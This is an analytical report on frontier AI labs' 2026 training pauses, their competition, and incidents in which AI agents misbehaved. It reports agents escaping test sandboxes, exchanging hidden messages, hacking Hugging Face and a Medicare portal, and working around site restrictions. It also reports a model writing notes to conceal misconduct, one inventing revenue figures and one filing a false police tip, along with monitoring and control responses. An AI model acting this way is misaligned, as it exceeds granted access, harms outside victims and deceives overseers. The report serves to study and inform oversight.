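OpenAI's first pause followed an accident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and stopped training for two weeks later that month. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and to the newest models meant for customers. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that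 the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework.

The Astra finding is the better test of an if-then commitment. After OpenAI made the finding on 7 August, its framework required stronger safeguards before development could resume, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Much of the work on Astra stopped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research, and new monitoring that increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones. In this case, a voluntary commitment delayed work at a leading company during a race.

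The pause did not delay GPT-6 Astra for long. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, at most five weeks after the finding, though The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that only a limited set of users got it at first. Altman had said in August that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

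Some readers quoted by 刘 suspected that safety might become the industry's standard excuse for training runs that were going badly, since outsiders cannot tell whether a run was paused for safety or because it was failing. OpenAI's finances are consistent with either explanation. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep training, which makes a pause more impressive, but it also has a strong reason to want a respectable explanation for a disappointing model.

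OpenAI had self-interested reasons to pause. Its agents had just attacked another company's computers, and a second attack could have led to lawsuits and new regulation. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been before any accident.

### The agreement of 12 September

Anthropic called for a slowdown in early June, and Altman did the same in late July, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, along with Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was considering a joint voluntary pause with rivals.

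Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later and Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Little of this committed anyone to slow down. Amodei bound Anthropic to only one step, accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same. Limits on the rate of progress were to come later, through coordination between companies, which might need the government's help to avoid breaking competition law. Musk and Hassabis expressed approval but announced no action. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which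 rents data-centre capacity from him.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", or rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Sacks opposed a slowdown, but his test was reasonable. Altman had some sympathy with the point, and wrote on 13 September that companies could start work on safety without new legislation or an exemption from competition law. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a joint slowdown.

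Another accident then forced OpenAI to stop again. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during a test contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and stopped running its most capable models internally. It used teams of agents to look for ways out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

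The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

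### Pauses and releases side by side

New models kept appearing despite the pauses. The dates for Google come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a website hostile to Amodei's proposals, and most of those for Anthropic come from Tech Trenches.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Pause or delay | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Keeps Mythos from general release | |
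| Late July to August | OpenAI | Stops reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks | |
| By 11 September | OpenAI | | GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stops training and internal use of its most capable models | |
| 22 September | Anthropic | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | | Four Gemini 4 models, ending with Gemini 4 Neon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
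| By the end of November | OpenAI | | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Postpones pretraining of its next model | |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The release broke no promise, although it looks hypocritical. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to slow their work, not stop it. Frontier models also take months to build, so those released in September and October were probably nearly finished by 12 September.

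For the same reason, Google's four releases are poor evidence of how it responded to the essay. Hassabis had not promised to hold anything back, and the models were probably well advanced when he replied. The releases still kept up the pressure on other companies. Google said that Gemini 4 Neon, which appeared nine days after Anthropic's new models, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, so the danger that most worried Amodei was also present at a company that had not paused.

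OpenAI and Anthropic mostly delayed work on future models while continuing to sell current ones. Competition would encourage this choice, since customers don't notice when a model they have never heard of is delayed. But it also makes sense for safety, because the next generation will probably be more dangerous and American law cannot stop a company from training it or using it internally.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

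The clearest case of restraint without an accident is the one Amodei described on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had taken several steps on its own:

- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.
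- It is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models. Over 100 more are to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
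- It held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

Amodei said in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. The delay is therefore a better test of voluntary restraint than either of OpenAI's pauses.

Sceptics doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice, since the products that earn money this quarter came out on time. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. The company alone decides when its security is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait, and it has not said that anyone will check which projects use the new model.

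The timing also gives reason for suspicion, because Anthropic published the essay 11 days after it listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised a record $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Amodei had also written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in several software companies fell, so investors were reacting to more than the safety news.

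The best evidence that the delay is real predates the essay. On 26 October, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had recently postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the schedule changed in some way. Embedded evaluators could in future confirm the dates and look at how staff use a new model during the 14 days, but they would have to publish their findings for rivals to rely on them.

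Six weeks is a long delay in this race. Amodei argues that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers.

The six-week delay looks small compared with how fast the technology is improving. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. At that rate, the remaining 46 weeks of a year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. This calculation overstates the slowdown, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and may recover some of the lost time. The delay can therefore be a commercial risk for Anthropic while doing little to help safety researchers catch up.

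The 14-day wait has the same limitation, because two weeks at the start will not change much if a new model needs months to help build its successor. The wait may be most useful as a trial, because Amodei wants the law to require a much longer one, and a company that has tried a short wait will know more about what it gives up by waiting.

### Pressure from the government and investors

Governments, as well as rivals, can pressure companies to abandon restraint. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence work. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the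 designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

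Anthropic kept its restrictions and suffered for it, which is evidence that companies under competitive pressure do not always give way. However, the dispute was about how a customer may use a model, not how quickly Anthropic builds the next one. Such a refusal can also win support from employees and other customers, while it is less clear who would support a slower training schedule.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the lost business. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer needs some of that ability to correct or restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous. If having it makes a company a less acceptable supplier, the government is rewarding developers that give it up while asking them to sign an accord on internal controls.

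Pressure from investors is less visible. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how much money safety has cost. It may make restraint a little easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to complain that the company misled them, but they can still sell their shares if a delay lets a rival get ahead.

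On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If he is right that being private helps, Anthropic's listing made it harder for Anthropic to sustain its own restraint. OpenAI's growing losses may also have made it a bad time to sell, and even private companies face pressure from investors who expect growth.

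### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how these companies would have behaved without competitors. Anthropic might have delayed pretraining by six months instead of six weeks. It might also have delayed by less than six weeks, since a company with no rivals has no need to impress safety-minded recruits.

The closest available evidence compares one company at different times. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week for a later model, o3. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and a shorter test is not necessarily worse, but a tester with a few days cannot find a danger that takes two months of work to uncover.

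This is more direct evidence of competition eroding safety than anything in the 2026 chronology, though it rests on anonymous sources and concerns one company. The pauses show that companies sometimes resist the pressure. In thezvi's view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. OpenAI's record also fits that description, since accidents prompted its pauses and it limited GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

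Outsiders' knowledge also depends on what the companies choose to announce. A developer that considers a pause and decides against it has no reason to publish the decision. The known cases probably make the industry look more cautious than it is, because a company gains more from publicising a delay than from admitting that it rushed.

The known pauses were also short, lasting from 11 days to about four months, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both still at the frontier afterwards. A company could accept each pause without giving up its chance of leading. A year-long delay would be a greater risk to that chance, especially if a rival was using its best model to build a better one. No frontier developer has yet faced that choice in public. Anthropic may come closer to it in January, if its security is still not good enough and Google or OpenAI has moved further ahead.

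## What AI incidents reveal about the safeguards

A company can stop or report a dangerous project only after it notices a problem. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access, and the developers often took weeks or months to find out. The known cases did little damage, but they were not staged tests, so they are useful evidence of how safeguards work in practice.

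### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never planned to release. Staff had left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and relied on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access to contain the models.

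OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and look for answers elsewhere. Some agents refused to join in, and one described the others' conduct as "clearly unethical". Most of the agents gained nothing from the attack, because they already had the answer they needed but misunderstood how OpenAI would score it.

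OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages and get onto the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity knocks out a shared server. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, makes repairs and resumes testing. |
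| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 to 20 July | After another alert, OpenAI discovers that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
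| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI. By the time OpenAI realised, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI's first statement stressed that its security team had discovered the unusual activity, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reported. That was true, but the alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network.

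The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). More capable agents might have used those credentials to hide their activity.

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version available at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved it using what it learned from the attack. More alerts might not have been enough, since staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the tests continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity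 that triggers one of its most serious alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

No AI law clearly required OpenAI to report the attack. The agents injured nobody, so in California a duty to report would probably depend on whether they had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. A lawyer could argue that their secret messages counted as such deception. OpenAI would then have had 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state, and it told the public within a day. But if the incident was the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own server, and OpenAI discovered it on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face.

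OpenAI's safety framework probably did not forbid the test either, because the company had not yet reported signs of a "critical" capability. The known consequences were a pause in training, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies, and a lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

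### The breach of an Australian government website

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. When it couldn't get some of the data from the site, the agent got around the restriction and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

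Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs, and it had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where officials first saw the message the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

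OpenAI said it had spent the four weeks between discovering the breach and notifying the government "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the government's time. But OpenAI could have given a provisional warning, as companies often do after a cyberattack, and a direct call would have reached a senior official sooner. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

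Australia had no dedicated AI safety law when an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare web portal. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australian criminal law prohibits breaking into computers, but prosecutors might struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach. A government taskforce is considering whether a crime occurred and whether the law needs to change. The incident has strengthened the government's case for AI legislation in 2027.

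The delay mattered more for safety than the stolen files did. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, it would have had three weeks to secure its tests before the agents attacked Hugging Face. It may have missed another warning. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in an incident much like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters revealed it, although some employees had known for weeks.

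### Anthropic's agents on real websites

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases among its own models. It began on 23 July and found three within a day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, with the earliest cases in April. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

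The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The misunderstanding explains how the attacks began, but it does not explain why one model, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that its target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from so few cases.

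A wider search found another break-in at the same testing partner and, in late September, a different kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its models had submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and obtained public data without paying the usual fee. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when a model cannot finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

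The best-known case began on 18 July. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, falsely claiming to remember a person near the scene. A spam filter caught the tip, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic and the police both made the incident public two days later. The company had prohibited the model from logging in or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. It believed the model was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone.

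Other cases went unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic's models sent 19 visa applications to a live US State Department website in August 2025 and another in May 2026, a department official said in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Nobody processed them, and Anthropic first reported them in October 2026, about 14 months after the first.

None of this fits the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic signed the White House accord the day after it found the false tip, but the accord's four layers of control set no deadline for telling victims. So Anthropic probably didn't break any AI rule by waiting nine days, though the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

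The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety, responded on 9 October by announcing that companies must notify victims and repair any harm. Ghaffary reported this as a new requirement in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The force called it "not optional" but, as PJ Media pointed out, did not specify a penalty.

### Delays compared with legal deadlines

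The table compares the three main cases with the reporting rules, although the rules probably did not apply to most of those cases. The break-in at Hugging Face counts as starting on 11 July.

| | From event to discovery by the company | From discovery to notification | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare website | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
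| Philadelphia police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| California | No limit | 15 days, to the state | No limit |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | No limit | 72 hours, to the state | No limit |
| EU Code of Practice | No limit | 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office | No limit |

If the California deadline had covered all three cases, OpenAI would have missed it in the Medicare case. Anthropic would have met it in the Philadelphia case but missed the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois are introducing.

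Most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came before the company knew what had happened, so shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped much. A deadline that starts at discovery puts no pressure on a company to look for incidents, and could even discourage it from looking, since a careful review will find more incidents to report. A duty to monitor agents, or to review records within a fixed period, would address the delay before discovery.

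The legal deadlines also apply to reports to officials, not to victims, so California could have received a prompt report about the Medicare breach without anyone telling Australia.

### How many incidents, and what changed

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI published six of these together in September and announced a new policy of publishing cases before it fully understands them. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes a model that used an exposed access key to look for revenue figures, failed to get them, and made some up. Another model uploaded a photograph from its task to a public service without permission.

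Far more cases may not yet be public. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September, according to an Axios report summarised in Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because it includes failed attempts to get around restrictions and some tests in which researchers were trying to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents had no known effect outside the company involved. OpenAI also warns that its published cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

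Rates from a single monitoring system are more informative. In one of the September cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had written instructions to itself in its working notes to conceal mistakes or misconduct. OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the notes it monitored during that model's training, compared with 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. The drop suggests that training can reduce the problem, but the rate would also fall if a model concealed mistakes without writing instructions to do so.

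The companies changed their testing quickly. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and tests where they can use tools. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also paused work in some training environments while it strengthened them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the most obvious route to a real website but makes the tests less realistic, and a model might behave differently once it is back online.

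Regulators have moved more slowly. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face. These could settle whether the AI Act's research exemptions protect a company whose unreleased model escapes and attacks someone else's computers.

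### Did competition cause the failures?

None of these incidents proves that a company cut corners to beat a rival. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic's problem began with a misunderstanding. The hacking tests were safety work, because companies use them to decide what safeguards a model needs. A laboratory with no competitors could have made the same mistakes with an unfamiliar technology.

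Some of OpenAI's decisions look hasty. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, and the company resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of a server. It also left its monitoring off. Monitoring uses computing power that could go towards better models, so companies in a race have a reason to limit it. But OpenAI blames poor communication between its teams and does not mention a deadline or a rival's release in its accounts. Staff may also have thought a test environment was safe enough without the protections customers get.

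Better evidence would be an internal message in which somebody asked for more time or monitoring and a manager refused because of a competitor. Such messages could emerge from the lawsuit or the investigations. For now, the incidents are about as consistent with ordinary error as with the theory that competition weakens safety work.

Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems during testing, so at least three competing developers had trouble containing their agents. Even if the cause was inexperience, competition may still make a catastrophe harder to prevent, because the companies need time to learn and a race discourages them from taking it.

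### Did the safeguards work?

An optimist can point out that nobody was injured and no patient's records are known to have leaked. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing details that the law probably did not require them to disclose, and OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to find break-ins dating back to April. Both companies then paused some of their work to improve security. The safeguards on their public products might also have prevented much of what happened. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

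That defence is least reassuring for models inside the companies, where these failures happened and the law is weakest. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares the danger to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people on the ground. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and its own defences stopped the attack.

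The critics' claim that outsiders noticed first is true of the Hugging Face incident, and a news agency made the wiki incident public. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the company found out before the victim did, but only after weeks when nobody noticed. The developers' safeguards also did little to limit the harm. It stayed small because the agents were looking for test answers and statistics, not trying to destroy anything, and because the police department's spam filter stopped the false tip.

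A serious attack would probably be noticed in less than 72 days, because a failing hospital or power grid is much harder to miss than a false tip. The largest of these attacks was discovered within days, but the agents behind it made little effort to hide and caused an outage. OpenAI took nine days to identify the agents as its own. In that time, a more capable group trying to avoid detection could have copied itself elsewhere, and stopping the original test would not have stopped the attack.

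## What experts, insiders and the public judge

The incidents of 2026 did little damage, so on their own they provide little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. People who know the field can weigh them with everything else they have seen, but their estimates depend heavily on who answers and how they interpret the question.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers in between. Each panellist needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

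Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other panellists volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than most experts. Only nine panellists said they worked for a frontier developer.

The first round, in September 2025, collected panellists' ratings of 24 risks and the reasons for their ratings. In October and November, panellists could revise their ratings after seeing the others' answers, and 214 people completed all three rounds. They rated only risks they said they knew about. 68 people rated "competitive dynamics" (a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely), and 155 rated "governance failure" (rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI).

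Panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by late 2030 at 16.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. The average severity for competitive dynamics was 3.49 out of 5, tied with the two other highest-rated risks. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at between 14% and 17%. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, its estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%.

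The panel also rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups were for dealing with the risks. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated about as high. Saeri and colleagues fear that competition could weaken both groups at once, because it penalises careful developers and tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules.

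There are good reasons not to take the percentages literally. The panel's "catastrophe" includes events far smaller than mass death or a lasting loss of human control, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The panel also gave all 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups of people, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions, so its 7% for competitive dynamics is close to the lowest figure it gave. When all 272 panellists chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

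The study is not fully independent of other work on AI races, either. Its co-authors, many of whom also served on the panel, include Cristian Trout, who argues for compulsory insurance, and The Anh Han, who helped run the race experiment with paired volunteers.

### From a risk to a verdict on a law

Even if the panel is right about the danger, its ratings do not show whether California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act is adequate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work, and they left "pragmatic" precautions undefined, so each panellist may have imagined a different set of policies. The survey also ended before SB 53 took effect, before the European Commission could fine a developer of a frontier model, and before the White House accord existed, so "business as usual" in 2025 did not include all the protections in place in December 2026.

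To judge a law, an expert also has to estimate how much it lowers the risk and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Two experts who both accept the figure of 16.6% can still disagree about the law if one thinks compulsory safety frameworks will halve the risk and the other expects companies to write vague frameworks and change nothing. Two others might agree that the law leaves a risk of 8%, which one accepts for the sake of AI's benefits and the other finds outrageous. Somebody who puts the original risk at only 1% could still call the law inadequate if it does nothing to reduce that risk.

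Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, citing American guidelines for dams. This is a good argument for doing more if the estimates are roughly right, but it does not show whether audits, licences or a halt would reduce the risk enough. The panellists differed about how hard the problem is. One saw "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", such as a jointly owned insurer through which developers police each other, but was less sure about rivalry between countries.

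### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030.

Coxon's account offers an informed judgement that voluntary restraint will fail, but no evidence that it already has. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere, but believed that no company could responsibly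 build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government action or a joint slowdown.

He gave more direct evidence about the race when he told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pressing ahead. In the formal models where each company would be careful if it trusted its rivals, exaggerated fear is enough to keep a race going.

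David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He objected to releasing a model, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards, arguing that the failures will become more serious as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done so, but two of its pauses followed accidents, which is the pattern Robinson criticised.

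Evan Hubinger still leads alignment science at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he said Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), so his estimate is mainly about future models.

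Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times the limit that Stuart Russell says applies to nuclear reactors. Other estimates are much lower, partly because they concern different events and periods. The two forecasting-tournament estimates come from Saeri and colleagues' review of earlier work.

| Who estimated | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Catastrophe from competitive dynamics, with no new precautions | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 16.6% |
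| Delphi panel | The same, with pragmatic precautions | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 7% |
| Forecasting tournaments | A far larger catastrophe, with around 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | The next decade | Over 10% |

Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because the specialists know more about AI but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

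### What insiders know and why they speak

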